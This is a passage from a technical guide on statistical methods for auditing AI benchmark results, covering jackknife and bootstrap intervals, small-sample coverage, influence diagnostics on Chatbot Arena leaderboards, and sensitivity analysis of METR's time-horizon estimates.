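Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated, which seems right. For an average score, the clustered formula is enough. The jackknife suits ratios and regression coefficients, and it has two practical advantages in an audit: it gives everyone the same answer, with no random draws, and it shows how far each family moves the score. The bootstrap is better when the interval should be lopsided or when there are several levels of grouping, as in METR's hierarchical bootstrap,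 which resamples families, tasks and attempts. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), a company engineering post, compares five versions for data with several model runs per input and recommends resampling whole inputs. (The jackknife+, a relative that gives intervals for individual predictions, belongs with conformal prediction.)

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

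Auditors often want to know whether a new model is more capable than the last one, and they can get a much narrower interval for the difference, without running more tasks, by comparing the models family by family. Suppose a second agent attempts the same 20 tasks and succeeds at 4, 4, 2, 3 and 1 in the five families, for a score of 0.7. If the auditor treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the 0.2 difference is √(0.177² + 0.146²), or 0.23. But both agents did well on the first family and badly on the last, and subtracting family by family cancels that shared difficulty. The differences are 0, 1, 0, 2 and 1 tasks, and the jackknife on these gives a standard error of 0.094 for the difference in scores.

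The squared standard error of a paired difference is SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B, where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across units. Miller recommends the paired version whenever practical, since even unrelated models tend to score poorly on the same questions. Pairing requires item-level results for both models, not just their published percentages.

Even so, the interval for the two agents includes zero, running from −0.06 to 0.46 with the multiplier for five families. With 1.96 it would run from 0.02 to 0.38, and an analyst who used that multiplier by mistake would report an improvement. Detecting a small difference requires a large test. In one of Miller's examples, a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, even with pairing.

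### Results that jump

The jackknife assumes that leaving out one unit changes the result only slightly. Medians, maxima and ranks either stay the same or change abruptly, so the jackknife can give meaningless uncertainty estimates for them without warning.

The jackknife is unreliable for medians, such as the median time an agent takes over a set of tasks. When the number of tasks n is even, leaving out any task from the faster half makes the median the slower of the two middle times, and leaving out any task from the slower half makes it the faster one. The jackknife standard error is therefore √(n − 1)/2 times the gap between those two times, and no other time affects it. The gap shrinks as n grows, but it still varies so much relative to its average size that the jackknife gives less than half the true standard error about 39% of the time, however large the sample. The bootstrap and a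 version of the jackknife that leaves out many tasks at once both work for medians in large samples.

The jackknife works worse for a maximum. If the longest task an agent completed took a person eight hours and the second longest took three, the jackknife standard error of the maximum is just under five hours, whatever happened on the other tasks. If both took eight hours, the standard error is zero. The bootstrap also fails, because about 63% of resamples include the top result and so give the same maximum. An auditor who needs to describe the best an agent can do should estimate a smoother quantity, such as the success rate on tasks of a given length.

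Leaving out one family at a time often gives a model's rank a standard error of zero. If a model stays in first place whichever family the analyst leaves out, its rank is 1 every time, even if its lead is half a point and a new set of families might easily reverse it. The simplest fix is to calculate paired intervals for the differences between models and report a tie wherever the interval includes zero. Statisticians have also developed intervals for ranks themselves, and *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) draws on that work.

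### Too few groups

Leaving out whole families works only if there are enough families to show how much they vary. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how quickly group methods become unreliable as the number of groups falls. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template has many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu had a small maths model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems. The standard deviation of scores across tests was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each.

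The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, but its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85%, still well short of 95%. Qiu also drew 40-task tests from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 coding tasks come from 12 software repositories. Resampling repositories gave 82% coverage with four repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one, because differences between repositories can't be estimated from a single repository.

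The missing information has to come from other data, so Qiu uses earlier results to estimate how alike items in the same group are. This intraclass correlation, ρ, is 0 when items in a group are no more alike than any others and 1 when they always have the same result. With V items per group, the analyst multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ). For templates, ρ was 0.74, so the factor is 2.77 with ten variants per template. For repositories, ρ was only 0.037, and the factor is 1.31 with 20 tasks per repository. The wider intervals had coverage of 93% to 98% on both benchmarks.

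The correction did not work for every score. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage with ten templates was only 76%. The formula can also suggest a correction that isn't needed, because it fits any grouping that explains variance. On a third benchmark, Qiu grouped problems by subject and difficulty, and the prediction fitted fairly well. But if every version of the test has the same mix of subjects, differences between subjects add no uncertainty, and the ordinary interval is already wide enough.

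### Small samples and the normal approximation

Most of these intervals also rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows roughly a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators shouldn't rely on the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, the normal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Both the normal and bootstrap intervals did worse with fewer items.

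They recommend two replacements for the normal interval when items are independent and scored pass/fail. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising. The Bayesian interval comes from assuming at first that all rates are equally likely, then updating on the results. Suppose a model complies with one of 50 harmful requests. The normal interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, and the Wilson interval from 0.4% to 10.5%. The Bayesian interval is almost the same as Wilson's. An auditor who used the normal interval would put the worst plausible rate at little more than half the figure the better methods give.

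The shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 items is smaller than the collapse Qiu found when templates were ignored, but it is an average over all accuracies. Safety tests tend to have rates near zero, where the normal interval performs worst. If the true compliance rate is 2%, a test of 50 requests will find no compliance 36% of the time. The normal interval then shrinks to a single point at zero and misses the true rate, so its coverage is about 64%.

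The simulations give the Bayesian method an advantage because they draw true accuracies from the same distribution it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal interval. Arawjo, who likewise warns against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, reports that one of Bowyer and colleagues' tools, a Bayesian method for paired pass/fail results, deteriorates beyond about 125 items. This is probably because the method relies on random draws from the prior, and fewer of them land near the answer as data accumulate.

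Wilson's interval assumes independent items, so it doesn't account for families. In the simulations with grouped questions, ordinary and clustered normal intervals both had too little coverage, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at every sample size. Survey statisticians have a rougher fix. They put the effective number of items into a small-sample formula. In the test with 25 families, the standard error of 1.8 points is about the same as for 90 independent items. Using 90 items instead of 500, the Wilson interval for the 3% compliance rate runs from 1.0% to 8.9%, with no negative values.

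### What guidance asks and what developers report

Official guidance now recommends uncertainty estimates but mostly leaves the method to the evaluator. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's statistical section names the randomness of model answers and the sampling of test items as two sources of variation. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results. This suggestion may be more valuable to an auditor, because the jackknife can't be run without item-level results.

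The other main document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent), along with several trials per item and, where possible, a power analysis to decide how many items a test needs.

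The Network also suggests, as a starting point, that evaluators tune their prompts on 70% to 80% of the items and keep the rest for the final score. On a benchmark of 200 items, that leaves 40 to 60 for the final score and roughly doubles the standard error. This split should also keep each family of related items on one side. When Qiu first split maths templates within difficulty levels, 28 to 37 of the original questions had easier or harder versions on both sides of the split.

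There is little evidence on whether developers follow such advice, and what exists is not encouraging. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to report at least some measure of statistical uncertainty, and for full credit they must also report the number of runs. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three frontier model reports from spring 2025, before the standard was published, against it to find specific ways developers could make their results easier to understand. For academic work, Arawjo cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

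When developers do show error bars, they usually show single standard errors, according to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. A reader who mistakes such a bar for a 95% interval will think the result is about twice as precise as it is. The formula used to calculate the bar may also be wrong. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave confidence intervals for many benchmarks, but Miller found that it used the pass/fail formula even for scores with partial credit, which makes intervals too wide. Meta's intervals were probably too narrow for reading tests with several questions per passage.

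## Finding the questions or votes that decide a result

A standard error does not show whether a few items in the sample produced the result. An auditor needs to know this, because they can inspect a few items individually and may find a wrong answer key, a mislabelled transcript or five copies of one question. The tools for finding the items that produced the result come from linear regression, which predicts an outcome y from one or more inputs x.

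### Leverage and Cook's distance

Suppose an analyst fits a line to five points with x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and y = 1, 2, 3, 4, 4. The first four points lie exactly on a line with slope 1. The least-squares line for all five, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances, is y = 1.68 + 0.28x.

Write X for the matrix with one row per point, containing a 1 (for the intercept) and the value of x. The fitted values are ŷ = Hy, where H is called the hat matrix:

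- H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

The leverage of point i is hᵢᵢ, the i-th entry on the diagonal of H. If yᵢ rose by 1, the fitted value at that point would rise by hᵢᵢ. For a line with one input, hᵢᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/Σ(xⱼ − x̄)², so leverage depends on how far the point's x is from the average, not on its y. The leverages add up to k, the number of fitted coefficients. Here k is 2, and the last point alone has a leverage of 0.92.

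Cook's distance combines leverage with the residual rᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ, the amount by which the point misses the line:

- Dᵢ = rᵢ²hᵢᵢ / (k s²(1 − hᵢᵢ)²)

The noise variance s² is the sum of the squared residuals divided by n − k, which is 2.88/3 = 0.96 here.

| x | y | Residual | Leverage | Cook's distance | Slope without this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.96 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.24 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
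| 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 4 | −0.48 | 0.92 | 17.25 | 1.00 |

The point at x = 4 has the largest residual, but deleting it leaves the slope at 0.28, while deleting the last point changes the slope to 1. The last point has a small residual because its high leverage pulls the line close to it. A line fitted to the other four points predicts 10 at that position, which differs from the point's actual value by 6. In general, this difference is rᵢ/(1 − hᵢᵢ), here 0.48/0.08.

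A large Cook's distance doesn't mean a point is wrong. If x were computing power and y a test score, the last point might be the only evidence that scores level off.

### From regression lines to leaderboards

For pass/fail results, analysts usually fit a logistic regression, in which the log-odds of passing are a linear function of the inputs. Plummer notes that approximate versions of leverage and Cook's distance are available here too, from the weighted linear regression that the software solves in order to fit the model. The first-order effect of giving observation i more weight is:

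- change in the coefficients per unit of weight = (XᵀVX)⁻¹xᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the fitted probability of a pass, and V is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The last factor makes surprising results count most. If a model has a 95% chance of passing an item, a pass contributes 0.05 and a failure contributes −0.95. (METR's curve of success against task length is a regression of this kind, and very easy tasks can pull on it.)

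Leaderboards based on preferences use a special case. On Chatbot Arena, a user sees two models' answers to the same prompt and votes for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model then gives each model i a score θᵢ such that:

- P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model that scores 1 higher than its opponent has a 73% chance. This is a logistic regression in which each vote's row of X has a 1 for one model, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. Only differences between scores matter, so the analyst fixes one score at zero. Chatbot Arena counts each win twice, and each tie as one win and one loss.

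No vote can be an outlier in the way x = 10 was, because the inputs are only 1, −1 or 0. A single vote has high leverage only if a model has very few votes. But when two models' scores are almost equal, even a vote with tiny leverage may decide which is ahead.

### Searching for the worst few votes

An auditor can test the effect of deleting each vote, but there are too many groups of votes to test them all. There are over a billion ways to drop four observations from 400, and trying them all at one per second would take more than 33 years, according to *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020). The paper defines the maximum influence perturbation as the largest change in a result from dropping at most a given share of the data. Its approximate maximum influence perturbation (AMIP) avoids the search by assuming that the effects of dropping single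 observations add up.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, adapted AMIP to leaderboards. To test whether model A's lead over model B depends on a few votes, an auditor would:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and record the gap θ_A − θ_B.
2. Use the first-order formula to calculate how much each vote adds to the gap.
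3. Sort the votes and select those that add most, until their total exceeds the gap or the selection reaches a limit such as 1% of the votes.
4. Delete the selected votes, refit the model exactly, and see whether B is now ahead.

To test who belongs in the top five, the auditor repeats this for pairs with one model inside the top five and one outside, starting with the closest pair. Huang and colleagues ran the tests of first place and the top five on about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer. Step 2 uses the formula given above instead of the one printed in their paper, because the printed version has an extra factor of p(1 − p), which would shrink the effect of surprising votes.

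### Two votes out of 57,477

At the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that deleting two of 57,477 human votes changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. On MT-bench, which has 80 multi-turn questions and used mostly graduate students as judges, they had to delete 92 of 3,355 votes to move Claude-v1 ahead of GPT-4.

| Data | Judge | Deletions that change first place | Share of all votes or games |
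|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Human | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Human | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Human | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | None | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Human | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

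Rankings based on human votes are not consistently more or less fragile than those based on AI votes. On Chatbot Arena, first place was more fragile with human votes, but on MT-bench it was more fragile with AI votes. The basketball ranking is nearly as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, even though nobody votes on who won a game, so a ranking can be fragile without careless judges.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench rankings are more robust than Chatbot Arena's because MT-bench uses expert judges and carefully written questions. The size of the leader's margin also matters. When they removed every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required dropping 38 votes instead of two. Removing the second- to fifth-placed models raised the number to 63. The MT-bench data cover only six models, so the leader there may have had no close rival.

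In one of the two decisive votes, a user had asked how to make Python classes that others could install with pip, a standard installation tool. In the other, a student wanted challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-4-0125-preview lost both, to the much weaker Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Vicuna's answer broke off in the middle of a word, and many of StripedHyena's project ideas had little to do with C++. GPT-5.1, which Huang and colleagues asked to compare the answers, judged GPT-4-0125-preview's clearly more helpful in the first case and more relevant in the second. (The paper is inconsistent about which model led at the start. Deleting two losses can only help the loser, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have overtaken GPT-4-1106-preview.)

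In MIT News' *Study*, Broderick suggests that such voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention, but adds that nobody can know. The two votes are weaker evidence of user error than they seem, because the formula gives the most weight to upsets and so selects votes that look like mistakes. It also ignores the content of the answers, so every other loss by GPT-4-0125-preview to Vicuna-13b has the same influence, and the search could have picked one where the vote was sensible.

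### What a flip proves

If the refit in step 4 puts B ahead, the auditor can be certain that deleting the set changes the ranking, but not that it is the smallest set that would. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) ran a similar search on largely the same data in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They needed five deletions on Chatbot Arena where Huang and colleagues needed two, and 179 on WebDev Arena where Huang and colleagues needed 18.

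The two teams may have treated ties differently, but Oyarhoseini and colleagues' other results also suggest that the figure of 179 is too high. They tested reversing votes as well as deleting them. Reversing a vote amounts to deleting it and adding the opposite one, so it should have about the same effect as two deletions. On their other six data sets, the number of deletions was between 1.5 and 2 times the number of reversals. On WebDev Arena, 12 reversals were enough. The deletion search there evidently missed much smaller sets, so a search that finds no flip is poor evidence that a ranking is robust.

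A flip can also occur simply because two models are nearly tied. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes 100 times. First place never changed on any data set except Chatbot Arena with human votes, where it changed 23 times. Deleting 1% of votes at random typically moves a gap by about a tenth of its standard error. If that reverses the top two models 23% of the time, the gap between them is only about 0.07 standard errors. The votes therefore provided almost no evidence about which model was better, and an ordinary confidence interval for the difference would have shown this without a search for decisive votes.

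Huang and colleagues answer that rankings based on intervals are fragile too. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which models share a place if their bootstrap intervals overlap. Changing the group in first place took 29 deletions with human votes and 75 with AI votes. On Search Arena it took 25, fewer than the 61 needed to change the single leader. But on both Search Arena and Chatbot Arena with human votes, the deletions only added another model to the leading group. A small change can do this if the model's interval was already close to overlapping. Oyarhoseini and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires the challenger's whole interval to end up above the leader's. This took 13 times as many changes on average, although in some rankings it still happened within their limit of 5% of the votes.

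The better defence of the method is that worst-case deletion measures something other than sampling error. If model A beats model B in 51% of a million votes, the standard error is 0.05 percentage points, so A's share is 20 standard errors above 50%. Yet deleting 20,001 of A's wins, about 2% of the votes, would put B ahead. With only 1,000 votes, A's lead would be well within sampling error, but reversing it would still require deleting about 2% of the votes. Broderick and colleagues explain this with a signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the effect relative to the variability of single observations. More data shrink the standard error but don't change this ratio.

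Whether 2% should worry anyone depends on which votes could plausibly be missing or different. If the votes are a random sample of the ones that matter, the standard error is the right measure and A is better. If next month's users will ask different questions, a shift equivalent to losing 2% of the votes is easy to imagine. The votes may not be independent either. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that the Arena data do not identify voters and that one person may have voted many times, so an auditor can't check whether leaving out a single prolific voter would change the result.

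Percentages of all votes also exaggerate the contrast between leaderboards. The Chatbot Arena data cover 64 models, so most votes involve neither of the top two. Two votes are about 0.1% of the average model's total there, while 92 votes are about 8% of the average model's total on MT-bench. The MT-bench share is therefore about 75 times the Chatbot Arena share, compared with nearly 800 times when both are percentages of all votes.

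### Observations that hide each other

Deleting points one at a time can fail badly when two of them are alike. If the five-point example had a second point at x = 10, y = 4, the slope for all six points would be 0.25. Deleting either copy would raise it only to 0.28, because the other would still keep the slope low. Deleting both would raise it to 1. Cook's distance for each copy is 0.07, compared with 17.25 when there was only one. The highest Cook's distance, 0.61, belongs to the point at x = 1, which lies exactly on the line through the first four points.

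Statisticians call the failure to detect the pair "masking" and the false alarm about the point at x = 1 "swamping". Both get worse when inputs are correlated or there are many outliers. In *Adaptive Influence Diagnostics in High-Dimensional Regression*, Soale and Lukman (2025) simulated 100 observations, five of them outliers. Cook's distance missed one outlier when the inputs were independent, and had more trouble with false alarms when the inputs were correlated.

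AMIP inherits the problem because it scores each observation separately and adds up the scores. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, identify three sources of error:

- **Missing leverage.** The first-order score omits the factor 1/(1 − h). In the original five-point example, it predicts that deleting the last point will raise the slope to 0.34, when the true figure is 1.
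- **Amplification.** Deleting c identical observations, each with leverage h, has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of deleting one. For the two copies at x = 10, h is 0.479 and the ratio is 25, whereas adding the effects would give a ratio of 2.
- **Cancellation.** Two observations can each have a large effect alone but a smaller one together, so selecting the top two can do less than selecting only the first.

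These errors can completely hide how fragile a result is. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 points with a downward trend and added ten points far to the right. The fitted slope was 0.52 with the ten points and −0.99 without them. When the researchers used AMIP to find the most influential 1% of points, it selected a mixture of ordinary points and outliers, and deleting those did not change the slope's sign. Correcting each score for leverage did not help either.

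The method that did work deletes the most influential point, refits, recalculates all the scores and repeats. In the example with two copies, the first deletion removes one copy and raises the slope only to 0.28, but the refit then reveals the other copy's influence. This stepwise method passed every test in the 2024 study except some that the researchers had built to defeat it. ("Greedy" can refer to either method. Hu and colleagues use it for selecting all the points at once, and the 2024 study uses it for the stepwise method.) The leaderboard study selected all its votes at once, which was enough to show that fragile rankings exist. An auditor who hopes to call a result sturdy should use the stepwise method, which takes seconds for a file of 500 test items.

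### Whether the influence exceeds chance

Even clean data has a most influential set of observations. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) provides a test of whether that set's influence is larger than chance would explain. The test uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest of many random quantities behaves. The analyst sets the suspect observations aside, divides the rest into blocks, and finds the most influential set in each block. The analyst then fits an extreme value distribution to the influences of those sets, adjusts it for the size of the full sample, and calculates the probability of an influence at least as large as the one observed.

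The test's results are often counterintuitive. In a data set on 20,800 law students, deleting 77 of them reversed the sign of one coefficient and made it statistically significant, but influence of that size was within the range expected by chance. Deleting a different set of 17 moved the coefficient only from −0.041 to −0.022, yet their influence was excessive according to the test (p = 0.019). A change of sign is therefore a poor guide to whether a set of observations is unusually influential, though it may still matter to anyone relying on the sign.

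So far the test covers only linear regression. Konrad and Kuschnig say that logistic regression and related models need further work, so the test can't yet be used for Bradley–Terry rankings or most pass/fail analyses. As a rough substitute, an auditor could simulate many sets of votes from the fitted ranking model and run the same deletion search on each. If the simulated leaderboards usually need about as many deletions as the real one, the decisive votes are not unusual.

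### What to do with a decisive item

An auditor who finds a decisive item should first read it, along with the model's answer, the grader's label and any near-duplicates. Sometimes the cause is obvious. In a data set of 1,295 sparrows, one odd bird hid a clear relation between head and leg length until Konrad and Kuschnig deleted that bird. They suspect that someone entered its two measurements in the wrong columns.

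The review is safer if the reviewers don't know which items are decisive, so the auditor can mix those items with randomly chosen ones and ask for a fresh label on each. If the review reveals an error, the auditor should look for the same error in every item, including those that favour the opposite conclusion. Deleting only a model's surprising losses would raise its score even if all the votes were honest, since a model with a 95% chance of winning each vote should still lose about one in 20.

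A sound item stays in the main analysis, and the report gives the result with and without it. In the earlier example of 500 harmful requests, this means reporting a compliance rate of 3% overall and 1.25% without the malware family. Readers can then decide whether malware requests matter for the intended use. Broderick and colleagues also advise against discarding fragile results, and suggest treating them as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations. For a leaderboard, it may be enough to report that two models are tied. Silently deleting the item is never acceptable, because readers could not tell whether it was removed to correct an error or to improve the result.

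### Use in safety evaluations

No published safety evaluation seems to search for the few items whose deletion would change the result most. Published applications to AI concern rankings of capability or user preference, and some use simpler deletions. For example, *DashArena* (2026), which ranks eight models on building interactive data dashboards, leaves out each topic in turn and finds that no model moves by more than two places. Safety researchers have tested other kinds of sensitivity. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) shows that rewording the instructions to an AI judge moved one model's measured rate of harmful responses between 13.3% and 37.5%.

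For a simple compliance rate, an auditor doesn't need AMIP, because it is obvious which items would change the rate most if deleted. If a developer had promised a rate below 2%, deleting six of the 15 compliances would bring the 3% rate under that limit. AMIP would be more useful for comparing models, and for regressions that predict dangerous capability from task difficulty or computing power.

Deleting cases is a poor way to test a finding that harm is rare. Removing five of the 485 refusals raises the compliance rate only from 3% to 3.03%, so the low rate looks very stable. But if graders had wrongly marked five compliances as refusals, the true rate would be 4%. An auditor learns more by reversing labels or adding plausible new cases, as Oyarhoseini and colleagues did with votes.

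## Testing how a headline number depends on the analyst's choices

Deleting items shows how much a result depends on particular data. A result also depends on the analyst's decisions, such as how to grade a partly harmful answer or which curve to fit, and more data won't settle those. A sensitivity analysis of those decisions has five steps:

1. Write down the claim and the main analysis, preferably before seeing any results.
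2. List the decisions behind the number, with the alternatives that an informed critic could defend.
3. Change one decision at a time, to see which ones matter.
4. Change several together, because their effects may overlap or reinforce each other.
5. Report the lowest and highest results beside the sampling interval, and say which decisions produced them.

In the earlier example of 500 harmful requests, counting the 20 partly harmful answers as compliance raised the rate from 3% to 7%, and leaving out the malware family lowered it to 1.25%. Doing both gives 26 of 480, or 5.4%, if none of the partly harmful answers were in that family. Whether a developer kept a promise to stay below 5% would depend on the grading rule, so the rule deserves more discussion than the sample size. We can't assign a probability to the range from 1.25% to 7%, because the analyst didn't make these choices at random.

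An analyst could also run all these calculations and publish only the most convenient one. With ten independent analyses, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of finding at least one difference that doesn't exist is about 40%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%. Analysts can guard against this by choosing the main analysis in advance and publishing every result. A critic can also mislead readers by adding poor analyses until the range of results is too wide to be informative, so each alternative needs a reason and, where possible, a test on held-out data.

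### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is a good example because METR has published its data and code, and several people have reanalysed them. The horizon is the task length at which METR predicts an AI agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes.

As of March 2026, METR used about 230 tasks in about 80 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second and none took more than 30 hours. For each AI model separately, METR fits a logistic curve:

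- P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 3 hours with a slope of 1.

Each agent typically attempts each task eight times. METR weights every task by 1/√(family size), so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four families of one. METR computes the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, resampling families, then tasks, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. This accounts for random variation in tasks and attempts, but treats the shape of the curve and the human times as fixed.

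Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon in March 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### One choice at a time

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a regularization penalty on β² that had made every curve too shallow for the data. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Later that month METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, by Alexander Barry, which tests many other decisions, mainly on Opus 4.6.

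In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. This happened because a logistic fit heavily penalizes failures on tasks where the curve predicts near-certain success. If an agent passes 90 of 100 attempts at easy tasks, for example, a curve that predicts 99.9% success on them has a log-likelihood of −69, while one that predicts 90% has −33. Failures on easy tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly across long tasks, where there is little data to constrain it, so it reaches 50% later. Removing the easy failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

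The test shows that failures on trivial tasks were raising the estimate for long ones, though the altered data aren't a defensible alternative analysis. METR tried several curves that are less sensitive to these failures. One gives all AI models the same slope. Another caps predicted success at 99.5%, since even skilled people sometimes fail at trivial tasks. A third, the Weibull curve, comes from survival analysis and treats failure at a task like a death. Others follow local averages instead of a fixed formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

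To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted each curve for each AI model, and measured how well it predicted the results on the missing family. Leaving out single tasks would have made the test too easy, because similar tasks would have remained in the data. The logistic curve with one shared slope predicted best. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8.4 hours, nearly a third below the headline figure.

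The choice of tasks had a larger effect. About 15% of them are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Removing them changed most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from four machine-learning optimisation tasks, where Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter; long tasks are so scarce that each has high leverage.

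Some choices hardly mattered. Dropping the family weights, or leaving out the shortest tasks, changed the horizons by less than 10%.

### Correcting for noise in the human times

METR measures a task's length by paying skilled people to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. When there is no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length. According to METR's analysis, 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four.

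The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times came out too high, so this noise makes an agent that solves them appear more capable than it is. As a simple check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate") estimates the bias by adding noise and watching what happens:

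1. Estimate how much noise the human times already contain.
2. Add λ times that much noise variance to them, refit the curve, and repeat. METR did this 200 times for each value of λ.
3. Fit a trend to the relation between λ and the horizon. METR used horizon = observed horizon × e^(bλ).
4. Follow the trend back to λ = −1, where no noise would remain.

For Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original, which implies that e^b is about 1.57. Along the trend, doubling the noise variance multiplies the horizon by about 1.57, so removing the noise should divide it by the same factor.

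The last step is weak because no data exist for negative λ to test the trend there. Individual simulations also varied widely, with the horizon rising by anywhere from zero to 150% when METR doubled the noise. METR therefore can't rule out a true correction anywhere between zero and 60%.

### Changing several choices together

METR tried the noise correction with different curves and with the private tasks alone. The table shows Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in hours. The uncorrected figures for the last three curves are calculated from METR's published percentage changes.

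| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks | All tasks, noise corrected | Private tasks, noise corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (headline) | 12.0 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

With the noise correction, every result lies between roughly five and eight hours. The table also shows that multiplying the effects of single changes can misstate their combined effect. Removing the public tasks multiplies the headline horizon by 0.60, correcting for noise by 0.64, and sharing the slope by 0.70. If these effects were independent, all three changes together would give 3.2 hours. They actually give 5.6 hours, probably because they partly correct the same fault, a shallow curve that depends on a few long tasks.

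METR also tried a local-average curve with no fixed formula. After METR added noise, this curve sometimes never fell to 50%, so it gave no horizon. That failure is at least easy to see. A logistic curve would still give a horizon, because it always crosses 50% somewhere, even if that is far beyond the longest task.

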